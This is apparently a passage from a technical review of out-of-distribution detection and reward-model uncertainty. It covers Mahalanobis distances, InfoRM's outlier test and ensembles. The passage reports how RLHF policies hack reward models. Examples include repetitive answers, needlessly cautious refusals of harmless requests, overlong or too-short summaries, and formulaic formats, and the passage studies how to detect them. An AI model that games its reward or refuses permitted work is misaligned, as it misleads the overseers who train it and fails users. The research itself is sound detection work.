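The reference set mattered just as much. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that a model may perform badly even on parts of its pretraining data, so they fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from responses that had passed a correctness check. A stock phrase such as the copyright notice would fail this check, which avoids a weakness of using a model's own output as the reference. On two question-answering datasets, dropping the check lowered the score by 0.2 to 0.3. But a Gaussian fitted to correct answers no longer represents what is familiar to the model, so distance from it measures unfamiliarity only loosely.

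The strongest versions depart further from OOD detection by training a linear regression on graded answers, using the distances from all layers and the probability of the response as inputs. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, one of them scored 0.816 for Llama, compared with 0.405 for the probability alone. This version needs little extra computation because the model has already produced the vectors. However, the regression does less well on unfamiliar data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same version scored 0.353 after training on that dataset and 0.122 after training only on others. The probability alone, which needs no training, scored 0.277.

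*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) extends the use of graded answers by computing each token's Mahalanobis distance to both correct and incorrect predictions. The distances use geometric features of the token's path through the layers of Gemma-3-4B. The incorrect predictions serve as a comparison set, much as the web pages do in the relative distance. Together, the two distances indicate whether a token is closer to correct or incorrect predictions, rather than whether it is out of distribution.

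### Mathematical problems

Mathematics is a hard case for feature distances, because very different problems can have the same answer. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on simple arithmetic word problems. They used other collections of word problems as near-OOD data, and competition-style problems in algebra, geometry and other fields as far-OOD data. The table shows average AUROCs.

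| Score | Llama2-7B, far | Llama2-7B, near | GPT2-XL, far | GPT2-XL, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 0.594 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.749 | 0.445 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Change between layers | 0.988 | 0.926 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem with output features to what they call pattern collapse. Different problems can have the same answer, as the sum 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4, and different numbers share most of their tokens. One set of easy arithmetic answers had 16,136 tokens but only 14 distinct ones. Samples of translations and summaries averaged under 6,000 tokens but had about 2,000 distinct ones.

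Collapse can't be the whole explanation. The smaller GPT2-XL was trained on the same problems with the same short answers, yet its output distance scored 0.793 on near OOD, compared with 0.445 for Llama2-7B. In a separate test with a general-purpose sentence encoder, Wang and colleagues replaced the short answers with full worked solutions. The AUROC still ranged from 0.40 to 0.92, depending on which fields of mathematics were used as the reference and OOD sets.

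Another problem with input features is that similar wording does not imply similar mathematics. With the same encoder, the sum 2+3+4 had a higher cosine similarity to a product of powers of $x$ and $y$ (0.83) than to 8−0+9 (0.65). Detection also depended on which topic was the reference. Counting problems were easy to detect with geometry as the reference (0.88), but geometry problems scored 0.45 when the reference was counting.

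Their own detector follows the distance through the network. It fits a Gaussian at every layer $l$, computes the Mahalanobis distance $f_l$ of the averaged output vector there, and scores the text by the average change from one layer to the next:

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} |f_l - f_{l-1}|$$

In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the features of familiar problems stabilized some way past layer 20, while those of unfamiliar problems kept changing. Two texts can therefore have nearly the same final vector but different scores.

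The figures are impressive, but they rest on one small reference set with 240 test problems. A smoothed version of the score, meant to reduce noise, fell to 0.570 on near OOD for Llama2-7B, so small changes to the method can erase the improvement. Wang and colleagues checked that their datasets were OOD by confirming that the problems exceeded the base model's abilities. A score that tracks difficulty would therefore do well on such a test even if it did not measure familiarity.

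### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most on averaged output vectors. Ren and colleagues got AUROCs above 0.93 with them on other newspapers, but Vazhentsev and colleagues found them close to useless. The models differ, but the difference in task probably matters more. An average over a whole summary is likely to reflect its topic and style, which change from one publisher to another. Good and bad answers to questions from a single dataset share most of their topic and style, so their averages may differ little. The choice of tokens therefore depends partly on the task, since averages can be enough to recognise a new source but may miss a wrong answer that depends on a few tokens.

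The breadth of the reference may explain another difference in AUROC. Darrin and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.92 on language shifts with models that each translate one language into English. They also prompted BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, to translate, using its known languages as the reference and German as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 in that test. The model changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

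The formula gives a reason to expect the effect. In a direction where the reference has variance 1, a text 3 units from the mean scores 9. If the reference includes many more kinds of text and its variance in that direction grows to 9, the same text scores 1 and looks ordinary. As with likelihood ratios, a background doesn't help much with a general assistant, because every text's relative distance approaches zero as the reference becomes as broad as the background.

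## Feature distance and disagreement in reward models

A reward model's scalar head computes the reward from the final-layer activations at the last token, so these activations are a natural feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. A Mahalanobis distance measures how far this vector lies from those of some reference responses. One can also estimate how much the reward could change without contradicting the preference data, either by training several reward models or by calculating the uncertainty in the scalar head's weights. A response can be close to the reference responses and still have a very uncertain reward, or be far from them and have a fairly certain one.

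### A bottleneck before the reward

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested whether hacked responses stand out by Mahalanobis distance. They first changed the reward model so that its features would hold little besides information about preferences. Their model, InfoRM, turns a prompt and response into the mean and variance of a Gaussian with 128 or 256 dimensions. It draws a vector $s$ from that Gaussian and computes the reward $g(s)$ with a small network that has no other input. The training loss for a pair is

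$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big)+\beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_c\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_r\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

where $q_c$ and $q_r$ are the Gaussians for the chosen and rejected responses, and $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the vectors drawn from them.

The KL terms penalize storing detail about a response. A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 for every response carries no information and incurs no penalty. A dimension that puts a response at mean 2 with variance 0.1 has a KL of 2.7 nats, which adds 0.27 to the loss when $\beta = 0.1$, so storing that detail lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference loss by more than 0.27. The penalty also pulls the vectors towards a single bell-shaped cluster, the shape that a Mahalanobis distance assumes.

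With compression, the reward model was at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate than a standard reward model on familiar preference data, and 0.4 to 6.2 points more accurate on four out-of-distribution benchmarks.

The outlier test has four steps:

1. Compute the vectors of responses from the starting model, before RLHF, and fit a mean and covariance to them.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2$ of each response from the trained policy.
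3. Convert $d^2$ to a p-value, the chance that a response from the starting model would lie at least that far out. If the starting model's vectors are Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions.
4. Flag responses with a p-value below 0.01. The flagged share of all responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

With 128 dimensions, $d^2$ averages 128 for the starting model's responses and exceeds 168 only 1% of the time, so the test flags any response above 168.

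### Hacked responses in InfoRM's features

Miao and colleagues ran the comparison with four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on prompts from 15 datasets. In every setting, the policy's hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while its other responses stayed close to the starting model's. When training used a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

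In a comparison of distance measures on one model (Llama2-7B) and one dataset (AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions), Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest. The groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for all of them. If InfoRM's features matched the standard normal distribution that training pulls them towards, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would nearly coincide. The difference suggests that the starting model's responses vary little in some feature directions and that hacked responses differ from them in those directions.

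Miao and colleagues present these results as plots. They report no AUROC, precision or recall for the test, even in the appendix, so readers can't tell from these results how many hacked responses the 0.01 threshold catches or how many good ones it flags.

The p-values are also hard to take literally, because Miao and colleagues adjust the data. They remap the features so that hacked responses stand out more, and they make the sample look more Gaussian by keeping only responses inside a high-probability region. Dropping the most distant familiar responses before fitting a Gaussian makes the fitted variance too small. In one dimension, dropping everything more than two standard deviations from the mean would raise a nominal false alarm rate of 1% to about 2.3%.

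GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked using instructions that listed three signs: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. A simple check for repeated sentences or stock refusals might also find many of these conspicuous faults, but the study doesn't include such a baseline. GPT-4 would probably miss responses that fooled both it and the reward model, as may have happened to the language-model judge in the tests by Bukharin and colleagues. The labels also don't cover responses that are unusual because they are very good.

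### Using the distance in training

The distance can also serve as a penalty. Miao and colleagues trained policies to maximise $r - \gamma D$, where $r$ is the reward, $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy in 39% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and the policy trained on InfoRM alone in 16%. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM had already removed visible hacking, the figures were 28% and 24%.

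The distance penalty beat InfoRM with the usual KL penalty by 57% to 13% on helpfulness and by 30% to 24% on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the freedom the distance penalty leaves the policy. A KL penalty discourages any change in token probabilities, while the distance penalty barely penalizes a response that uses quite different words but has nearly the same features as the starting model's.

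The win rates are better evidence that the penalty works than the low MOP of the penalised policies. A policy trained to keep its Mahalanobis distance small will produce few outliers by that distance, even if it exploits the reward model in some other way.

### The same comparison in ordinary features

Miao and colleagues also tested whether hacked responses appear as outliers in the features of a standard reward model. Those features were more scattered than InfoRM's, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that the outlier test and the distance penalty apply only to InfoRM's features.

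This failure matters as much as the success with InfoRM for a developer who already has an ordinary reward model, because a Mahalanobis distance computed on that model's features may flag the wrong responses. But the evidence for the failure is also weak, since it consists of a t-SNE plot. t-SNE reduces many dimensions to two and preserves which points are neighbours much better than how far apart they are, so a Mahalanobis distance in the full feature space could do better or worse than the plot suggests.

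The proposed explanation is plausible. Ordinary features keep details that are irrelevant to preferences, and any of them can make a response an outlier. On the cookery site, a sound recipe for crocodile steak might be an outlier only because the meat is unusual. If the type of meat does not help predict which recipe judges prefer, InfoRM's training encourages it to discard that detail, and the recipe can lie near the centre.

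This would reduce false alarms but make the distance a poorer general measure of unfamiliarity. A detector built on InfoRM might miss a prompt shift that a detector built on ordinary features would catch. These misses may not matter much for detecting reward hacking, since InfoRM computes the reward from $s$ alone and a detail missing from $s$ cannot raise the reward.

InfoRM can monitor policies trained on a different reward model. The rising MOP came from policies trained on a standard reward model, and InfoRM was used only to examine their responses. Stopping training when the MOP rose improved those policies on two datasets, and they then outperformed policies trained with a KL penalty. A developer could therefore keep an existing reward model and train InfoRM on the same preference data to detect outliers.

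### Uncertainty in the scalar head

Distance ignores what the preference data say about the reward. A Bayesian treatment of the scalar head takes this into account. Suppose that the features are fixed and the reward is $r(x,y) = w^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. Before seeing any data, give each weight in $w$ a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Let $d_i = \phi(x_i,y_c) - \phi(x_i,y_r)$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$. The negative log of the posterior probability of $w$ is then, up to a constant,

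$$L(w) = \sum_i -\log\sigma(w^{\top}d_i) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $p(1-p)$ with $p = \sigma(z)$, so the curvature of $L$ at its minimum is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$. Since the reward is linear in $w$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)] = \phi^{\top} H^{-1} \phi$$

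*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses this formula without the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$, which would need recomputing whenever $w$ changed.

The variance is similar in form to the squared Mahalanobis distance, $(\phi-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu)$, but $\Sigma$ measures how responses vary across the whole reference set, while $H$ measures how the two responses within a pair differ. A feature can vary a great deal across the reference set without ever differing within a pair.

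Suppose the cookery site's reward model has two features, correctness and fluffiness. Correct recipes have a correctness of 1 and faulty ones −1. Half the dishes are fluffy, like soufflés, with a fluffiness of 3, and half are flat, like crackers, with −3. The data hold 1,000 comparisons, each between a correct and a faulty recipe for the same dish, so every $d_i$ is $(2, 0)$ or $(-2, 0)$. Judges prefer the correct recipe 72% of the time, which makes $p_i(1-p_i)$ about 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$,

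$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 801 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Response | Correctness, fluffiness | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct soufflé recipe | 1, 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Recipe with extreme correctness | 6, 0 | 36 | 0.2 |

The soufflé recipe is typical of the data, since its squared distance of 2 is the average with two features. But its reward is very uncertain, because none of the 1,000 comparisons shows whether judges like fluffiness. More comparisons of the same kind would not reduce that uncertainty. The recipe with extreme correctness is unlike anything in the data, yet its reward is almost certain, because every comparison helps determine the weight on correctness.

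Some of the uncertainty about the soufflé does not matter in practice. For two responses to the same prompt, the useful quantity is the variance of the difference in their rewards:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)] = (\phi_1-\phi_2)^{\top} H^{-1} (\phi_1-\phi_2)$$

A correct and a faulty soufflé recipe are equally fluffy, so fluffiness cancels out of the difference between their rewards, and the standard deviation of that difference is only 0.07. For the fluffy and thin pancake recipes, at (1, 3) and (1, −3), the standard deviation is 6, even though both recipes are typical by Mahalanobis distance.

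The certainty about extreme correctness depends on assuming that the reward keeps rising linearly. Suppose the "correctness" feature really counts numbered steps, which correct recipes in the data tend to have more of. A policy could then write recipes with 60 tiny steps and earn a high reward that is nearly certain under the Bayesian calculation. Mahalanobis distance would flag these recipes. It seems better at catching a policy that takes a rewarded quality too far, while the variance of the difference is better suited to comparisons the data never covered.

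Miao and colleagues argue that their distance penalty is equivalent to a cautious form of reinforcement learning that uses the least favourable scalar head that still fits the preference data reasonably well. Their proof replaces the sum of the $d_i d_i^{\top}$ with twice the corresponding sum for the starting model's features, which is valid if the two responses in each pair are independent and the features average zero. But two responses to the same prompt usually share its topic. In the cookery example, $d_i d_i^{\top}$ has 4 and 0 on its diagonal, while independence would give averages of 2 and 18. So the equivalence fails for exactly the features that the comparisons leave undetermined.

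### Uncertainty from last-layer features

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, propose a score that works on any trained reward model with a linear head:

$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{\phi^{\top}M^{-1}\phi}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i \big(\phi_{c,i}\phi_{c,i}^{\top} + \phi_{r,i}\phi_{r,i}^{\top}\big)$$

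Here $\phi_{c,i}$ and $\phi_{r,i}$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and $b$ is a constant. The score takes little compute because $M^{-1}$ needs to be computed only once.

The score is derived as a bound on the error of the reward, but $M$ sums over single responses instead of differences between the compared responses. In the cookery example, $M$ has 2,001 and 18,001 on its diagonal, so the score assigns low uncertainty to fluffiness. Like Mahalanobis distance, and unlike the Bayesian variance, it ranks the soufflé recipe as far more certain than the recipe with extreme correctness. The bound cannot hold for a feature like fluffiness, because the preference data are equally probable whatever weight that feature has. In practice, the score is closer to a measure of familiarity than to the uncertainty of a scalar head trained on comparisons.

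It may still be a useful warning of reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The larger model labelled comparisons for training a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and they flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then trained a policy on the smaller model's rewards with no KL penalty, to provoke as much hacking as possible.

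The score rose as the gap between the smaller and larger models' rewards grew, both on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size, tracked the gap less closely. On summaries, disagreement among the ensemble's models did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models did not help. A Gaussian process, a more flexible Bayesian method that used the same features, did about as well on dialogue. But on summaries its uncertainty rose sharply between training steps 100 and 500, when the rewards were still accurate.

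Reward hacking and unfamiliarity both tend to increase during training, so a score could track the gap without identifying which responses at a given step have inflated rewards. Zhang and colleagues plot the relationship but do not report an AUROC for individual responses.

They also used the score in training, this time with reward models trained on human preferences. They subtracted it from each response's reward and compared the resulting policy with one trained by ordinary RLHF. On 200 dialogue prompts, the policy trained with the penalty won 67 comparisons and lost 54, a margin that could be due to chance. On 100 Reddit posts, it won 50 and lost 30.

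Penalizing each response separately assumes the worst case for every response, even when no single scalar head could produce all those errors at once. If one response has a fluffiness of 3 and another −3, a head that gives fluffiness too much weight overrates the first and underrates the second. AdvPO, the main method of Zhang and colleagues, therefore looks for the plausible scalar head that is least favourable to the policy's responses on average. It also subtracts the average reward of reference responses to the same prompts, which cancels features shared by all responses to a prompt.

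AdvPO beat ordinary RLHF by 31% to 20% on dialogue and by 75% to 18% on summaries. Much of the gain on summaries probably came from the reference responses, which were good. When ordinary RLHF used them too, AdvPO's lead narrowed to 55% to 39%.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble estimates uncertainty more directly. Developers train several reward models on the same preference data and measure how much their rewards for a response differ. In the cookery example, models with different random starting weights would all learn roughly the same weight for correctness, but their weights for fluffiness would stay near their starting values. The models would therefore disagree about soufflés.

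Reward models can agree about every preference but differ in the overall level of their rewards, which would look like disagreement. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* uses the same centring penalty as Eisenstein and colleagues and notes that practitioners often overlook it.

Coste and colleagues argued for ensembles in a 2023 study that used a model to generate preference labels. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the study concluded that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. Miao and colleagues take several methods from it, including averaging the rewards, using the lowest one, and lowering the average when the models disagree. Their results offer some indirect support for ensembles. On helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, InfoRM's policy beat the policy trained on a single standard reward model by 59% to 14%, but beat the one trained on an ensemble's lowest reward by only 44% to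 18%.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a more mixed conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the random seed for pretraining or only the seed for fine-tuning. Both did better than single reward models, and varying the pretraining seed worked better. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same outputs. When one model picked the best of several responses, models with the same pretraining seed scored that response higher than models with different ones did. This gap persisted at three billion parameters, the largest size tested.

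Even ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

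Adding more models of the same kind would probably not fix errors that the models share. Models disagree where the preference data leave the reward unclear, but they often share an error because they learned it from those data. If judges in the data usually preferred longer summaries, every model will learn to reward length, and the Bayesian variance of the scalar head will be small for the same reason. A feature distance does not depend on disagreement, so it could still flag a summary much longer than any in the reference set. Neither method would flag a summary that is only slightly too long.

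Disagreement may be more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues relied on disagreement between two reward models, and people confirmed most of the errors. But a language model was trained to write those responses, so the results do not show how often disagreement on ordinary responses indicates an error. The attacks also cannot find a response that both reward models overrate.

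### Two comparisons from 2026

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward's uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks that share one language model's features;
- an ensemble of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a whole language model;
- a DPO model run several times with random parts of its final features switched off;
- the Bayesian scalar head.

The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some were general models from the Qwen3 family, and others had already been trained extensively as reward models. *RewardUQ* trained each method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench.

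Each method gives every response a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses in a pair do not overlap. If $a$ is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $t$ the share that it ranks confidently and correctly, and $f$ the share that it ranks confidently and wrongly, the main score is

$$\frac{t}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{f}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

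A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with 50% confident and correct and 2% confident and wrong, scores 0.54.

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small networks, which cannot change the language model's features, did much better with a model already trained as a reward model. With a general model, the adapters and the DPO method did better.

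The rule for confidence may understate the Bayesian head's confidence because it treats the two responses' rewards separately. The rewards for the correct and faulty soufflé recipes each have a standard deviation of 3, so their ranges overlap and the prediction counts as unconfident, even though the preference data determine the difference between the rewards almost exactly. Scoring the uncertainty of that difference would avoid the problem.

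RewardBench differs from the training datasets, so the test probably includes some distribution shift. But the main results do not separate familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones, so they do not show whether uncertainty is higher for less familiar inputs. *RewardUQ* also leaves out reinforcement learning to evaluate the uncertainty estimates on their own.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a reward model to predict a range of ratings for each response. The model outputs quantiles, such as the rating that a response should exceed only 10% of the time. For that quantile, the training loss penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. Pan and colleagues then use held-out ratings to adjust the ranges so that they contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. The width of the range measures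 the model's uncertainty about that response's rating.

They want to use this width in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In their example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good tip gets a reward of 8, and a long, repetitive answer full of bold text gets 20. Since the group's average is 9, training would discourage the good tip and strongly encourage the long answer. Their remedy multiplies each response's influence by

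$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ comes from the width of the response's range and $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is an estimate of the real variation within the group. If the signal variance is 4 and a response's noise variance is 36, that response keeps only a tenth of its influence.

Pan and colleagues tested only the predicted ratings. For each of three datasets, every method picked the half of the test responses that it was most certain about. They then measured how well the method predicted the ratings of those responses, using $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

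| Responses tested | HelpSteer, $R^2$ | HelpSteer, squared error | UltraFeedback, $R^2$ | UltraFeedback, squared error | PKU-SafeRLHF, $R^2$ | PKU-SafeRLHF, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 1.481 | 0.850 | 0.173 |
| Half chosen by an ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.881 | 0.110 |
| Half chosen by Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.794 | 0.383 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

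Pan and colleagues' method did best on all three datasets. However, the ensemble looks much weaker by $R^2$ than by squared error. On UltraFeedback it cut the squared error by two thirds, while $R^2$ rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. Together, these figures imply that the ratings in the ensemble's chosen half had a variance of about 1.3, compared with 3.4 for a random half. For the same squared error, $R^2$ is lower when the ratings vary less, so it understates how accurate the ensemble's confident predictions were. Each method also made its own predictions, so the scores depend on the quality of both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates.

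The test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses, so this experiment includes no deliberate shift. The 90% guarantee does not cover shift either, because it assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less true as a policy trains. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift could make the ranges unreliable, and they leave broader tests of RLHF to later work. They report reduced reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments do not measure it.

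Distribution shift may be a particular problem for ranges learned in this way, because their width reflects how much ratings vary among similar training responses, for example when judges disagree. A response unlike any in the training data may get a wide range, but the loss does not require this. An ensemble or a Bayesian scalar head ties uncertainty more directly to a lack of similar training data, provided that the response is unusual in a direction the comparisons did not cover.

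## Whether an unfamiliar output is a bad one

Developers often want an OOD detector to warn them when a model's output is wrong, but an unfamiliar text can be good and a bad one can be familiar. The table gives an example of each combination of familiarity and quality, using the summariser that Ren and colleagues trained on BBC articles. The last example is real and the others are invented.

| Article | Good summary | Bad summary |
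|---|---|---|
| Familiar | BBC report of a trial; the summary gives the right verdict | BBC report of a trial; a fluent summary says that the jury acquitted a man it convicted |
| Unfamiliar | CNN report of a trial; the summary gives the right verdict | CNN report of a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police; the summary is "All images are copyrighted" |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar articles flags both CNN reports and neither BBC report, so it withholds a good summary and lets the false verdict through. The false verdict is probably more harmful than the copyright notice, because readers would spot the notice without any detector.

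### From telling datasets apart to catching errors

Suppose a detector gives every unfamiliar article a higher score than every familiar one, so that its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is 1. Suppose also that within each group the score has no connection with the quality of the summary. Let $b$ be the share of bad summaries that come from unfamiliar articles, and $g$ the share of good summaries that do. The chance that a random bad summary scores higher than a random good one is then

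$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-g}{2}$$

With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar articles, this gives:

| Bad summaries of familiar articles | Bad summaries of unfamiliar articles | AUROC for catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.40 |

The detector is perfect in every row, so the differences come entirely from the summariser. When a shift ruins most outputs, unfamiliarity is a good warning sign. This may be true of the reward-hacked responses that stood out in InfoRM's features. The legal translations, which were better than translations of familiar text, are closer to the last row.

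*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that researchers mostly evaluate classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a system in use receives a mixture of both. This criticism also applies to work on reward models and generated text.

### Withholding poor summaries

Selective generation means showing a model's output only when its predicted quality is high enough. To test scores meant to predict quality, Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 from each of four sources. Each summary's final rating was the median of three workers' ratings. The average ratings were 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat transcripts.

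The study used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well each score agreed with the ratings. This is the share of summary pairs that the score ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.256 means the score ranks 63% of pairs correctly. In the table, a positive number means a higher perplexity or distance went with a lower rating.

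| Score | BBC | CNN and Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chat transcripts | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input, relative Mahalanobis | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output, relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Input, binary classifier | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| Perplexity and output distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
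| Perplexity and both distances, regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

The binary classifier was the best of these scores at recognising CNN articles, but it had the lowest correlation with quality over all four sources. This is probably because it barely distinguished other newspapers from chats.

The last column makes the distances look more informative than they are. With 100 summaries from each source, three quarters of all pairs compare summaries from different sources. A score can therefore do well by ranking the sources in the right order, even if it cannot tell a good summary from a bad one within a source. The input distance does this, with a correlation of 0.336 overall but close to zero for three of the four sources. An operator who knows each document's source could get much of the same benefit by refusing to summarise chats.

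The correlations within a source are also imprecise. With only 100 summaries, chance will often produce a correlation of up to about 0.13 in either direction. So the output distance may be unrelated to quality on BBC articles, and perplexity may be unrelated to quality on chats.

### Why perplexity and distance complement each other

Ren and colleagues explain the advantage of combining scores by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Perplexity reflects ambiguity in the data, such as an article that one could reasonably summarise in several ways, while distance reflects a lack of training data. The model has enough relevant training data for BBC articles, so small differences in distance mean little, but its uncertainty about the next word is informative. On chats, the model's probabilities are a poor guide to quality because it was trained on a different kind of text, but distance still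 reflects how far a chat is from the training data.

This account fits the table only partly. If distance measured just a lack of training data, input distance should predict quality about as well as output distance. On Reddit stories, the correlation was 0.017 for input distance and 0.214 for output distance. This difference suggests that output distance partly detects poor summaries themselves.

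The simpler way to combine the perplexity and distance scores is to convert each to a percentile and add the two. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets 115, just above the 110 for a summary at the 60th and 50th. Among CNN and Daily Mail articles, the two with the highest combined scores both had the summary "All images are copyrighted", which the raters gave 1 out of 5. The third-highest score went to "It's all change in the world of Poldark", a vague summary of an article about a television drama, which they gave 2.

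The regression did slightly better, at 0.422, but it learned its weights from a random tenth of the data, using an automatic measure of quality. That sample apparently included the unfamiliar sources, so the 0.415 for added percentiles is a fairer estimate of what an operator could expect on sources nobody has collected in advance.

Combining the scores also helped with translation, where quality was measured with BLEURT instead of human ratings. Over all datasets, perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.286 with BLEURT, and perplexity combined with the input distance had a correlation of 0.361. COMET, a separate model trained on human judgements of translations, reached 0.336.

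Ren and colleagues conclude that perplexity becomes a worse guide to quality as text becomes less familiar, though less so for translation than for summaries. Their translation results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Perplexity's correlation with quality was 0.309 on held-out familiar sentences and about 0.22 on verses from the Koran, medical text, computing text and subtitles. But on the other five unfamiliar datasets, the correlation was higher than on familiar text, ranging from 0.337 to 0.389, with legal text the highest.

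When the researchers withheld summaries in order of the combined score, those of Reddit stories and chats were the first withheld. Nearly all the BBC and CNN summaries remained until the researchers had withheld 30% of the total. Among translations, those of the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles were the first withheld, and the well-translated legal sentences were among the last.

### Filters that discard good translations

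To measure the effect of filtering more directly, Darrin and colleagues set each detector's threshold to withhold about 20% of familiar sentences, then compared the average BLEU score of the remaining translations with the average before filtering.

Filtering out sentences by Mahalanobis distance improved average translation quality under one kind of shift and slightly reduced it under another. Translation models did very badly on text in the wrong language, with a BLEU of 18.3 compared with 60.5 on familiar text. The filter removed 60% of the unfamiliar sentences and raised the overall average from 50.1 to 55.3. Text from another field lowered BLEU much less, to 43.3 compared with 46.9 on familiar text. The filter removed 63% of that text and more than a third of all translations, but the overall average fell from 46.2 to 45.4.

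Maximum softmax probability did even worse on text from other fields. Filtering with it lowered the average BLEU of the remaining unfamiliar translations from 43.3 to 33.4, so it must have withheld mostly good ones.

Likelihood, with AUROCs of 0.78 for the wrong language and 0.73 for another field, was a weaker detector than the Mahalanobis distance in this study. But it was a much better filter, so a developer who chose between them by AUROC would have picked the worse filter. Averaged over both kinds of shift, filtering by likelihood raised BLEU by 7.2 points while withholding 26% of the sentences. Filtering by the Mahalanobis distance raised it by 2.2 points while withholding 34%.

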